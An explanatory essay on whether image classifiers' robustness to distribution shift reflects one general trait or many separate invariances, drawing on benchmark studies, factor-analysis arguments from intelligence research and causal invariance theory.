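# Is robustness to distribution shift one general trait or many separate invariances?

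## The question and the two explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "lighthouse" or "teapot", to a picture. Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs and then measure how often it labels new photographs correctly. When people use it on pictures that differ from that collection in various ways, it usually makes more mistakes. The fewer extra mistakes a classifier makes, the more robust it is.

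Suppose a team's classifier does well on sketches, but the team also cares about blurred photographs and photographs from another country, which it has not tested. Should the result on sketches raise its confidence about the other two? Perhaps it should, because a classifier that recognises a lighthouse in a line drawing must have learned something about the shape of lighthouses, and shape survives both moderate blur and a change of country. The argument against is that these changes are different kinds of change. A drawing lacks photographic texture, a blurred photograph lacks fine detail, and a French pharmacy looks unlike an American one because people built it differently, so a classifier could cope with one change without coping with another.

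Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, put together tests of all three kinds: artistic renditions of everyday objects, 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and French shopfronts for a classifier trained only on North American ones. Some training methods helped with the renditions and the blur but did little for the French shopfronts. Yet models that do well on one test often do well on others, and researchers disagree about why.

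### Terms and test sets

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. In-distribution accuracy is measured on new data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data from a shifted one. A model has an invariance when its output stays the same while a particular irrelevant property of the input changes. If f is the model, x an input and T the change (such as a blur), invariance to T means that f(T(x)) = f(x). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a test for invariance that applies T to inputs from the training distribution, keeps their labels, and measures accuracy on the result. Nobody can write down the T that turns an American shopfront into a French one, so "invariance" is a looser idea for shifts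 of that sort.

Raw out-of-distribution accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that is better in general tends to be better on shifted data too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts:

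effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Here β is a baseline, fitted to ordinary models that had no special robustness training. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% in distribution and 75% out of distribution, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B wins on the shifted test by a point, but it has lost 14 points where A lost 5. For a baseline, one can borrow the line that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, fitted for one shifted test: 1.11 times the in-distribution accuracy, minus 20.2 points. An ordinary model at 80% would then score 68.6% on the shifted test, and one at 90% would score 79.7%. A's effective robustness is +6.4 points and B's is −3.7. (Taori and colleagues fit their own baseline on a rescaled axis, but the subtraction is the same.)

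High effective robustness does not guarantee a better model. Taori and colleagues tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. On one shifted test built from video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among networks of one standard design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on that test by an average of 8.5 points.

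Much of the evidence on the question comes from image classifiers of 2018 to 2023 and from a small number of datasets:

- ImageNet is the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 images for training and 50,000 for testing by the count in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).
- ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, though the ranking of models hardly changed.
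- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 artificial corruptions (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, got 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes wrong and 63.9% of the renditions.
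- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified.
- ObjectNet consists of 50,000 photographs that paid volunteers took in their own homes, with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, report a 40–45% drop in performance on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.
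- Waterbirds, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pastes birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background, and in testing only half do, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) sets out.

The background in Waterbirds is a spurious attribute, a property that predicts the label in the training data but does not cause it, so the relation can change. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

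### One common cause, or one invariance per shift

The common-factor view is that one underlying property of a model drives its robustness to many shifts. The usual candidates are the diversity of the data in pretraining (a first, broad round of training before a model specialises) and feature richness, which is how many different label-predictive features a model's internal representation makes available. For example, a classifier that recognises birds only by their beaks will fail whenever a shift hides or distorts beaks. If it can also use outline, posture and plumage, it can fall back on those features, even under shifts that nobody anticipated. The number of features it can use is a property of the model, so on this view it should affect results on many tests at once.

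Several findings fit the view that robustness is one general trait. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts was training on more diverse data. The gains were small, and some models trained on far more data showed none. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models and found that pretraining often helped across quite different shifts. They suggest that a pretrained representation may already be invariant to properties such as scale and colour. Different models can also share weaknesses. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, classified only about 2% of them correctly. The one-trait view requires only that a single property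 shift robustness in the same direction for most shifts, even if the amount varies.

Researchers report results in a way that assumes something like this view. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged a model's errors on the 15 corruptions into one number, and wrote that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are so varied. Benchmarks still average this way. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which tests models that predict the paths of road users, scores each model on two dimensions and averages each dimension over all the shifts. An average is fine as a summary, but if the shifts are unrelated, it describes only the particular mix of tests that went into it. *The Many Faces of Robustness* objects that people treat robustness as "a single scalar property like accuracy", when Hendrycks and colleagues found that "robustness is not so simple".

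On the separate-invariances view, each shift tests a different invariance, which a model can have or lack independently of the others. The best argument for this view is the definition of invariance. If T blurs an image and f(T(x)) = f(x) for every input x, blurring the test images cannot change the model's accuracy, but this does not imply that f(S(x)) = f(x) for some other change S. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) states a guarantee of this kind that covers only the source of the data, such as the hospital a record came from. If a model's output would stay the same had the record come from another source, its expected error does not change when the relation between source and label changes, provided the overall frequency of each label stays fixed.

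Training need not supply the missing invariances either. Wiles and colleagues describe a model that learns to name shapes from red and blue examples. Because colour varies in training, the model can learn to ignore it and so recognise green shapes, but this does not teach it to ignore anything else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a model to handle other types. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) states that, for language models, there is no a priori reason why success on one shifted test set should carry over to another. Defenders of this view attribute the correlations between tests to overall accuracy, overlap between the tests, or the choice of models.

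Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, compared 98 models on the standard test sets and on DollarStreet, a collection of photographs of household objects from 54 countries. For each point gained on ImageNet, models gained about 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and 1.4 on a set of sketches, but only 0.5 on DollarStreet. The gap in accuracy between European and African households more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. A common factor could still explain these results, because accuracy on DollarStreet closely tracked ImageNet accuracy, though it rose more slowly. But a good score on sketches is a weak guide to the size of the benefit elsewhere.

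*Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) more recently tested a different task, predicting commuter flows from satellite images. RemoteCLIP performed best on US counties, but its performance fell sharply on other continents. AlphaEarth, which was trained with geographic information, did a third better than RemoteCLIP when transferred to the UK. DINOv3 transferred poorly despite its large volume of pretraining data. This counts against the quantity of data alone as the common cause of robustness, though not against its diversity.

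An intermediate position is that shifts fall into a few families, and that robustness carries over within a family but much less between families. *The Many Faces of Robustness* suggests that changes in texture and local image statistics form one family, which doesn't include geographic changes. Taori and colleagues separate natural shifts, which use unmodified images, from synthetic ones, which alter existing images. Wiles and colleagues instead sort shifts by their statistics into three cases: a property is tied to the label in training but not in testing, some of its values are rare in training, or some are absent from training. In their experiments, the best method depended on the case. Artificially generated training images worked best when a property was tied to the label only in training, and pretraining worked best when some values were rare.

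These groupings conflict. Real and simulated blur belong to the same family if shifts are grouped by texture, but to different families if they are grouped by whether the images are natural or synthetic. This is the weakness of the middle position, which makes a real prediction only if researchers define the families before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can fit almost any pattern.

### What each view predicts

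Four kinds of observation bear on the dispute.

| Observation | Common-factor view | Separate-invariances view | A few families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between shifted tests across models | Positive for nearly all pairs | Often positive as well, because general accuracy lifts every score | Positive for most pairs, strongest within a family |
| The same correlations at equal in-distribution accuracy | Still positive for most pairs | Near zero or of mixed sign, unless two tests involve the same invariance | Positive within a family, weak between families |
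| More diverse pretraining data | Gains on many shifts, including kinds of variation the new data lack | Gains only on shifts whose variation the new data contain | Gains across whichever families the data cover |
| Training against one shift | Gains on other shifts too, if the training raises the common property | Gains on that shift only, with others unchanged or worse | Gains on related shifts, little elsewhere |

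Under either explanation, scores on different robustness tests should correlate across models, so plain correlations do little to distinguish the two. Comparing models at equal accuracy is more informative. The usual tool is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two scores after regressing in-distribution accuracy out of both. Partial correlations can still mislead when tests overlap. For example, the images in ImageNet-C are lightly compressed JPEG files, so its noise test is also a mild compression test.

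The effect of pretraining data is hard to interpret because it is hard to know what the data contain. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images barely changed ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R, from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram images cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. The paper notes that Instagram has many artistic renditions. ImageNet-R may therefore hardly have been a shift for models pretrained on Instagram, and the improvement may not reflect a general benefit of broad data.

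Training against one shift comes closest to a direct experiment, but a gain that doesn't spread to other shifts doesn't rule out a common factor, because the model might have learned a narrow trick that leaves the common property unchanged. Gains that do spread are therefore more informative. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) hints at such spreading. Its method, designed for changes in how common each label is, also held up when the mix of subgroups changed and when the data came from a later period. The suggested explanation is that these broader shifts also change the error rate class by class, which would make them related to the original shift. This result fits the middle position at least as well as it fits a general trait.

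### Choosing a model from a few tests

The dispute matters most when someone has to choose a model to use, and in-distribution accuracy is often not enough to decide. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with about equally good in-distribution performance. They found such procedures in medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. Models that differed only in the random seed used in training could behave quite differently on stress tests, evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour. Researchers still use stress tests for this purpose in clinical prediction and other fields, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025).

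If a common factor governs robustness, a few demanding stress tests are enough to rank candidate models, and the top-ranked model is a sensible choice even for shifts that nobody tested. If invariances are separate, a team has to list the changes its model will meet and test each of them. In the shopfront data, for example, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on new images like those in its training set, 28.6% on images from an older camera, and 27.7% and 28.3% on images from two earlier years. A team that tested only those changes would have called the model robust, but its error rate on French shopfronts was 56.7%. This example is limited evidence, because the researchers could find no conspicuous visual difference between the cameras or the years, so those tests may simply have been easy.

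The same thing can happen when a model passes a nontrivial test. Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT 30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 86.0% accuracy on one shifted test set and 49.7% on a second, where guessing gives 50%. An average over tests also can't reveal a dependence that none of the tests checks for. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A good score on blurred images would not have revealed that reliance.

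## What correlations between benchmarks can and cannot show

Suppose 50 image classifiers are tested on ten robustness benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks correlates at about 0.6. A single trait that makes some classifiers robust would explain this, but so would a thousand unrelated invariances if each benchmark depends on enough of them. Psychologists have argued about the same ambiguity in intelligence tests for more than a century, and their mathematics also applies to classifiers and benchmarks.

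### One factor

First standardise the scores on each benchmark, so that across classifiers they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the one-factor model, a classifier's score on benchmark i is then

score i = wᵢ × G + noise i

Here G is the classifier's level of the unobserved factor, also standardised, and wᵢ is the loading of benchmark i. The noise is independent of G and of the noise on every other benchmark. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their scores, averaged over classifiers. The terms that contain noise average to zero and G² averages to 1, which leaves wᵢ × wⱼ. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

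The one-factor model goes back to Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), which tried to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Shalizi's *Factor Models* (2016) describes how Spearman checked the model. If there is only one factor, then for any four tests, the correlation of 1 with 2 times the correlation of 3 with 4 must equal the correlation of 1 with 4 times the correlation of 2 with 3, since both products equal w₁w₂w₃w₄. School grades approximately passed this check once Spearman left out music, and he concluded that a general factor of intelligence must exist. Shalizi points out that this was a fallacy, because the correlations can fit this pattern even when there is more than one factor. Larger batteries of tests later failed the check, and psychologists responded by adding more factors.

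A table of positive correlations is even weaker evidence. According to *g, a Statistical Myth*, a 2007 essay, algebra guarantees that such a table has a leading factor on which every test loads positively. In the essay's 1,000 simulations of five imaginary tests with random positive correlations, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, even though the simulations included no common cause.

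### Many independent abilities

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to build a counterexample to Spearman's argument for such a factor. He made up ten tests from 145 dice, scoring each test as the sum of its dice. Of these dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards two to five each, so none counted towards all ten. The expected correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of dice. For example, tests with 20 and 21 dice that share five correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. On average, the resulting correlations differed by only 0.016 from those of a one-factor arrangement, and Thomson estimated that it would take more than 1,000 subjects to begin to tell the two apart. He and his students threw the dice for an imaginary class of 36 boys, and the scores passed Spearman's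 test for a general factor.

Thomson acknowledged that he had chosen the overlaps by hand, so the experiment did not show whether such a pattern was likely to arise without design. In his later versions, each test draws at random from a large pool of independent abilities, and the pattern still appears.

Suppose robustness consists of a pool of 1,000 independent, equally weighted invariances, and each benchmark depends on a random 60% of them. Two benchmarks then share 360 of their 600 invariances on average, so their expected correlation is 360/√(600 × 600) = 0.6. A single factor on which both benchmarks load about 0.77 gives the same correlation, because 0.77² ≈ 0.6. The overlap varies by chance, but about 95% of pairs would still correlate between 0.575 and 0.625. If one benchmark instead depends on 90% of the pool and another on 40%, their expected correlation is √(0.9 × 0.4), again 0.6.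 In general, the expected correlations match those of a one-factor model in which each benchmark's loading is the square root of the fraction of the pool it uses.

Standard goodness-of-fit tests do not help distinguish one general trait from many separate ones. Shalizi simulated 50 subjects taking 11 tests that drew on 500 independent abilities, then fitted a single factor. The factor accounted for 42% of the variance, and the goodness-of-fit test did not reject the one-factor model (p = 0.24). Over 200 repetitions, the test rejected that model about as often as it would have if the model had been true.

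The example depends on the benchmarks being broad. If each tested a random 5% of the invariances, the expected correlation would be only 0.05. High correlations are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the separate-invariances view, in which each benchmark tests one invariance and nothing else links the scores. But they are compatible with a version in which each benchmark tests many invariances. ImageNet-R plausibly does, because it is such a mixed collection.

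Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. Tredoux argues that an ability that can contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, and that the fraction of the pool a test uses is Spearman's loading under another name. This is right as algebra, but *Measuring mental capacity* argues that Thomson's and Spearman's theories imply radically different accounts of how the brain works, even though it calls them "statistically indistinguishable". The difference matters for classifiers too, because an engineer might raise a single trait with a single method, whereas a thousand independent invariances would need many methods or very varied data.

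### Abilities that help one another

Correlations can also arise with neither a shared cause nor shared components. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted equations that ecologists use for species that help one another grow. In their mutualism model, each mental process xᵢ develops according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

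where aᵢ is its speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from process j (the sum runs over all the other processes). Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each process ends above its own limit by an amount that depends on the others.

The simulations had 1,000 people and 16 processes with independent limits. Without mutual help, the correlations between processes were close to zero. With every Mᵢⱼ at 0.05, they rose to about 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well. The correlations looked much the same when van der Maas and colleagues removed the help and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as they would under a common cause. With help at 0.05, process i ends at (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits)/1.05. The processes correlate because their final levels all include the same sum, although no single variable in the model represents general ability.

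Invariances could similarly help one another develop while a network trains. Learning to ignore backgrounds might make it easier to learn shapes, which might help with unfamiliar viewpoints. But van der Maas and colleagues wrote their equations for child development, and features in a network may also compete for limited capacity.

Processes that help one another can also produce correlations that look like a few families of shifts. When processes helped others in their own group strongly (0.08) and those in other groups weakly (0.02), the analysis recovered four groups, whose factors were correlated with one another.

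A correlation matrix alone therefore cannot show whether the cause is a common factor, a pool of separate invariances, or invariances that reinforce one another, but it can rule out some versions of these explanations. If the four-test check fails by more than sampling error allows, one factor is not enough, and van der Maas and colleagues note that some patterns of mutual reinforcement, such as a circle, match no factor model. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests also using the geometry of the scores. With one factor, the noise-free scores of all subjects lie on a line, while a large pool of abilities imposes no such limit. The proposed test would have difficulty distinguishing such a pool from Spearman's own theory, which also moves scores off the line because it gives each test a specific ability in addition to the general one.

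### Holding in-distribution accuracy fixed

With classifiers there is an obvious candidate for G, namely overall accuracy, and researchers can measure it. The partial correlation removes it. If A and B are scores on two shifted tests and C is in-distribution accuracy,

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

The product r_AC × r_BC is the correlation that A and B would have if accuracy were all that linked them, and the denominator rescales what remains after subtracting it. Suppose both shift scores correlate at 0.9 with in-distribution accuracy. The product is then 0.81 and the denominator is 0.19. A raw correlation of 0.81 between A and B gives a partial correlation of 0, while 0.90 gives 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and 0.75 gives about −0.32. Two shift scores can therefore have a high raw correlation whether their partial correlation is positive, zero or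 negative.

The same arithmetic makes partial correlations fragile. With 20 independently built classifiers, the 95% confidence interval around 0.47 runs from about 0.02 to 0.76. Imperfect measurement can also produce a positive partial correlation when no separate robustness trait exists. If one general ability drives every score, and it correlates at 0.95 with in-distribution accuracy and at 0.947 with each of two shift scores, then each shift score correlates with in-distribution accuracy at 0.9, as before, and the two shift scores correlate with each other at 0.897. Their partial correlation, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, is 0.46.

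A partial correlation near zero can mislead in the other direction, by hiding a common factor. If a rich set of features raises accuracy on both ordinary and shifted photographs, controlling for in-distribution accuracy removes part of the proposed general trait. A zero shows no link between the two shifts beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, but it does not explain why some models are more accurate than others.

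### Four choices behind a factor count

Researchers often count the factors behind a whole table of scores, as Djolonga et al. and Wenzel et al. did for robustness. The count depends on four choices, and recent analyses of language models show how much each can affect it.

The correlation between two benchmarks depends partly on which models are included. Suppose two scores are unrelated within each of two equally large generations of models, but the newer generation averages two within-generation standard deviations higher on both. Across all the models, the scores correlate at 0.5. Shalizi gives the general result that for any factor model with q factors, some mixture of q + 1 distinct groups has the same means and correlations. An apparent robustness factor could therefore reflect little more than the difference between networks with broad pretraining and networks without it.

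Release dates have this kind of effect in practice. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 language model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Regressing out release date lowered this share by 14.9 percentage points. Part of the apparent general ability was therefore the tendency of later models to be better at everything, though Zhu notes that this tendency includes real progress. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a larger change between periods. On four benchmarks, the leading component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The drop is weak evidence at most, because these groups contained only eight and four models.

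Some results are less sensitive. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tests the creativity of 83 language models in six domains, found one dominant factor that remained stable across 500 random subsamples of 60 models and after a domain was removed. But a random subsample keeps roughly the same mix of old and new models, so its stability is only weak evidence that the factor would hold in a different population of models.

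The choice of tests can create a leading factor almost by itself. Suppose a battery contains 15 corruption tests that correlate at 0.8 with one another, plus five tests that are uncorrelated with them and with each other. The leading component would account for 61% of the total variance but would describe only corruptions. A researcher can also strengthen a factor by dropping tests that don't fit it. In the first random example in *g, a Statistical Myth*, one factor explained 56% of the variance in five imaginary tests. Dropping the test that loaded weakly on it raised the figure to 68%.

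The Kaiser rule for deciding how many factors to keep is to retain every component with an eigenvalue above 1. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a component accounts for, where 1 equals the variance of a single benchmark. But even unrelated scores produce some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. Parallel analysis therefore generates random data of the same size many times and keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the random ones. A permutation test gets its random data by shuffling each benchmark's real scores among the models. In *AGC-Bench*, the 95th percentile for random data was 1.53, and the leading eigenvalue in the real data was 4.89.

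Zhu contrasts an analysis that found three factors in 29 models with one that found eight in 60 models, using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for total variance explained. The two analyses also used different tasks, so the choice of rule may not be the only reason their factor counts differ. The rules sometimes agree, as in Zhu's data, where both kept one factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), parallel analysis of 156 language models also kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Both sets of scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

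The rules could agree on one dimension even if there were more. The leading component in Zhu's data explained 79.4% of the variance, leaving about 2.5 units of variance for the other 11 components. A second component would have needed 40% of that remainder to pass the Kaiser rule. The rules could miss a modest robustness factor in the same way if a factor for overall accuracy were large. Shalizi recommends choosing the number of factors by how well they predict new data, and Zhu ran a related test by hiding one benchmark at a time. Three factors predicted the hidden scores on benchmarks of paid professional work better than one factor did with a linear method, but worse with decision trees.

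When an analysis keeps two or more factors, many different sets of loadings imply the same correlations, and rotating the axes converts one set into another. In this invented example, the axes rotate by 45 degrees.

| Benchmark | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Blur | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
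| Sketches | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Paintings | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

Before rotation, there is one general factor and a small contrast between corruptions and drawings. After rotation, there seem to be two equally important specialised factors and no general one. Both versions imply a correlation of 0.58 between benchmarks in the same pair and 0.40 between benchmarks in different pairs, so no amount of data on these scores could favour either version.

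An oblique rotation, which lets factors correlate, is less likely to hide the general tendency. Here it could give each pair its own factor, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two factors. Zhu used an oblique rotation for this reason. Several factors can therefore be compatible with a general trait, so the reader has to look at the correlations between them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the analysis of 29 language models, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

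### Changing one cause at a time

The rival explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one supposed cause and leaves the others alone. Suppose a treatment works only through a common factor and raises it by half a standard deviation. Benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on that factor should then gain 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15 standard deviations. If the first gains 0.45 and the others gain nothing, the treatment did not work through the common factor alone.

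*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model* (2020) presents formal tests based on this reasoning. They use an outside variable, which for classifiers could be the diversity of their pretraining data. One test needs at least three scores to estimate how reliably each reflects the factor. The other does not need those estimates, so it requires fewer assumptions. Passing such a test does not prove that the factor is a real cause, but failing it is often more informative than a poor fit to correlations.

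Under mutualism, by contrast, a gain in one process would spread to the others. In the simulation with 16 processes, raising one process's own limit by one unit would eventually raise that process by 1.14 units and each of the others by 0.19. The spread takes time because the other processes have to grow in response, so an experimenter who edits a finished network without further training should see less spread than one who makes the change early in training.

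If robustness is a pool of independent invariances, the effect of a treatment depends on how many of them it changes. In the example with 1,000 invariances, raising one by a standard deviation would add only 0.04 standard deviations to the benchmarks that use it and nothing to the other 40%. Raising a random 100 by the same amount would add about 2.4 standard deviations to every benchmark, since each uses around 60 of them, and this would look like a gain in one common trait. Pretraining on broad data may well change hundreds of invariances at once, so gains on many benchmarks do not show which view is right. But if training against blur alone raised scores on sketches and foreign shopfronts by the amounts their loadings predict, the separate-invariances view could explain this only if the training had changed many other invariances too.

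## What causal theory says about robustness to several shifts

If training a classifier to handle blur also improves its results on sketches, the training has probably strengthened something that both tests depend on. Causal theory suggests one candidate, stable features, which are properties of the input whose relation to the label stays the same across the shifts in question. The theory also explains how a model can gain one invariance while becoming more vulnerable to another shift.

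### Predicting from causes

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a label Y that depends on its direct causes and on random noise:

Y = g(direct causes, noise)

An intervention is an outside change to how a variable gets its value. If interventions act only on variables other than Y, then the function that determines Y from its direct causes and noise stays the same, as does the noise, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes does not change. In a linear model, a predictor that uses exactly those causes therefore has the same error however much the other variables change. If a predictor omits a direct cause, or uses an indirect cause in its place, its error may change.

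One of their examples comes from gene knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, although none of the experiments knocked out that gene. Among cells with the same activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer statistically significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

The guarantee does not cover interventions on the label, such as new annotators who distinguish cups from mugs differently. It can also fail if the interventions act on a hidden common cause of the label and its causes. And it assumes that the predictor can observe the causes. Blurring a photo of a lighthouse does not change the lighthouse's shape but makes it harder to see, so a classifier that relies only on shape can still lose accuracy. The theory therefore applies more directly to a changed background, as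 in Waterbirds, than to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

### One stable feature and two spurious attributes

A small linear example can produce both a common factor and a trade-off. The label Y has variance 1, and X is a stable feature that causes it. S1 and S2 are spurious attributes that depend on Y in the training data:

Y = X + noise of variance 0.5

S1 = Y + noise of variance 0.4

S2 = Y + noise of variance 2

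Least squares, which minimises mean squared error, weights each source in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its noise variance. X, S1 and S2 have precisions of 2, 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 5, so their weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the error is 1/5, or 0.2. Breaking an attribute means replacing it at test time with its noise alone, so that it has no link to Y.

| Model | Ordinary error | Error with S1 broken | Error with S2 broken |
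|---|---|---|---|
| X, S1 and S2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| X and S2, retrained without S1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Better X, with S1 and S2 | 0.077 | 0.143 | 0.084 |
| X alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better X alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After retraining without S1, the model is unaffected by changes in S1, but its weight on S2 doubles to 0.2, and breaking S2 now gives an error of 0.60 instead of 0.25. Experiments on real classifiers have found similar trade-offs. The "better X" leaves variance 0.1 in Y instead of 0.5. With it, the model depends less on both attributes and does better on both shifted tests, although nobody trained it against either shift.

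Both results follow from one formula. Let V be a model's ordinary error and s the noise variance of an attribute that it uses. The weight on that attribute is V/s, and breaking it raises the error by

V² × (2/s + 1/s²)

which is 11.25V² for S1 and 1.25V² for S2. The better stable feature lowers V from 0.2 to 0.077, so it cuts both rises by the same 85%. V² acts as a common factor here, although it affects the S1 test nine times as strongly as the S2 test. Removing S1 doubles V, so the rise from breaking S2 quadruples, from 0.05 to 0.20.

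By the formula, if models use all three inputs and differ only in the quality of X, their in-distribution error determines how much each shift raises it. The two shifted errors then cannot correlate among models with equal in-distribution error. But a model can reach an error of 0.2 with a single stable feature that leaves variance 0.2. Its error stays at 0.2 under either shift, while the original model's rises to 0.65 under one and 0.25 under the other. In a population with both kinds of model, the shifted errors would correlate even at equal in-distribution error. A positive partial correlation could therefore mean that models differ in how far they rely on stable features in general.

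Invariance learned from data extends only to what varied in the data. Suppose the training data come from several environments that differ only in the link between S1 and Y. The relation of Y to X and S2 together is then the same in every environment, so the most accurate predictor that passes a test for invariance is the one in the table's second row, which does badly when the link between S2 and Y breaks. The method of Peters and colleagues is more cautious. It finds every set of variables that gives an invariant prediction and keeps only the variables common to all those sets. Here it would keep none, because Y has the same distribution in every environment and so even the empty set passes. Ruling out S2 would require an environment in which the link between S2 and Y changes.

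### Invariance to a change nobody can make

For many shifts, no one can produce the altered input. A program can blur a photograph, but it cannot easily rewrite a product review as though its author had liked the product. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for such cases. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant when a change in Z alone never alters its output:

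f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. Nobody observes both versions of a review, so Veitch and colleagues derive statistical conditions that an invariant predictor must meet in ordinary data. These conditions depend on the direction of causation.

Suppose a program predicts a film's star rating from a review and should ignore the film's genre. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label causes the input. Among reviews with the same rating, the program's predictions must be independent of genre. Suppose another program predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful and should ignore whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading, so the input causes the label. If positive sentiment and helpfulness also share a common cause, such as the type of product, the program's predictions must be independent of sentiment across all reviews, rather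 than within each level of helpfulness.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, a language model, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In an artificial test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the words carried a signal correlated with the rating. Flipping the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the penalty that matched the causal direction, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the mismatched penalty. On real reviews, one task was to predict whether a product was tagged "Clothing" while ignoring sentiment. On this task, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives than no penalty did.

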